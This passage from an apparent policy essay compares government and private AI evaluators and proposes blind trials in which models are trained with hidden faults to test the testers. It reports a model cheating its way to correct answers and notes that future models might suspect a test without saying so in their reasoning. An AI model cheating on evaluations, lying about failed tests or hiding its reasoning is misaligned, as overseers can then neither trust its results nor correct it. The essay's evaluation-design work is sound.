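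Evaluators can also read a model's written reasoning for signs that it suspects a test, but this may become less useful. The British institute found that frontier models increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning and can better control what their reasoning shows when asked to. A future model might suspect a test without writing so.

### Comparing testers on the same model

Government and private testers have often examined the same model. In a survey by the Future of Life Institute (2025), OpenAI said it had worked on outside testing with the American and British institutes, METR, Apollo and Pattern Labs (now Irregular). It also said it had given third-party assessors early versions of o3 and the final release candidates. OpenAI reported on the findings "where possible and relevant", so readers saw only what it selected. Nobody published a comparison of what each tester had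 found and missed.

OpenAI describes its independent testing as open-ended, with outside teams applying their own methods. This is a good way to find unexpected problems, but it makes the testers harder to compare, because one team may look for deception while another studies laboratory work.

Open-weight models allow a fairer comparison between testers, since all of them can have the same access. AISI, the British institute, agreed with CAISI's comparison of GLM-5.2 to Claude Opus 4.6 on narrow hacking skills. On longer simulated attacks, AISI found the model closer to Claude Opus 4.5, which puts the lag at seven months instead of four. This second opinion was useful because a defender worried about complete break-ins could expect a slightly longer head start. But the two testers belong to governments that work together closely, so their agreement on narrow skills is not fully independent.

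A wider range of evaluators tested GLM-5.3: CAISI, Fasano and colleagues for Anthropic, Irregular, and Japan's AI Safety Institute. The Japanese institute reported on 30 October that the model was more than twice as good at developing attack code as its predecessor, according to 日本時事新聞 (*中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価*, 2026). Pogorelec (2026) reports in *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* that Irregular also caught the model cheating.

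All four testers found strong hacking skills, which makes that conclusion fairly secure. Irregular's finding about cheating suggests that a private tester can add to a government assessment focused on capability. But the four used different tests, and the later testers could read the earlier results before they started. A tester who gets an unexpected score may recheck its work until the score is closer to the others'.

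A blind trial would be much more informative. As in the proficiency test that NIST could use to accredit laboratories, an organiser would train hidden faults, such as a habit of lying about failed tests, into some open-weight models and leave others unchanged. CAISI, two or three private evaluators and a commercial auditing firm would get the same models, computing budget and four weeks. None would know which models had faults or what the others had found. They would submit their reports before the organiser revealed the answers.

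The trial would need many faults to produce a clear result. If one tester can find 80% of such faults and another can find 60%, the weaker tester would still tie with or beat the stronger about 22% of the time in a trial with only ten faults. A reliable comparison would take roughly 80 faults for each tester, spread over enough models that finding one fault does not reveal the others. The trial also needs the unchanged models to show false alarms, because a tester could find every fault by flagging everything.

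If government testers were best at testing for weapons skills and private evaluators were best at testing for deception, that would support dividing the work between them. If all did about equally well, officials could choose between them on cost, speed and freedom to publish. Artificial faults may be easier to find than natural ones, so the organiser should also compare testers' findings about real models with what emerges over months of public use.

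Auditors need a different trial because they check companies as well as models. With the board's agreement, a company could switch off monitoring for a few harmless internal tasks, or leave an unnecessary connection open in an empty test network, and see whether the auditor notices. The board would then compare the faults it knew about with what the auditor reported and what the company allowed the auditor to publish.
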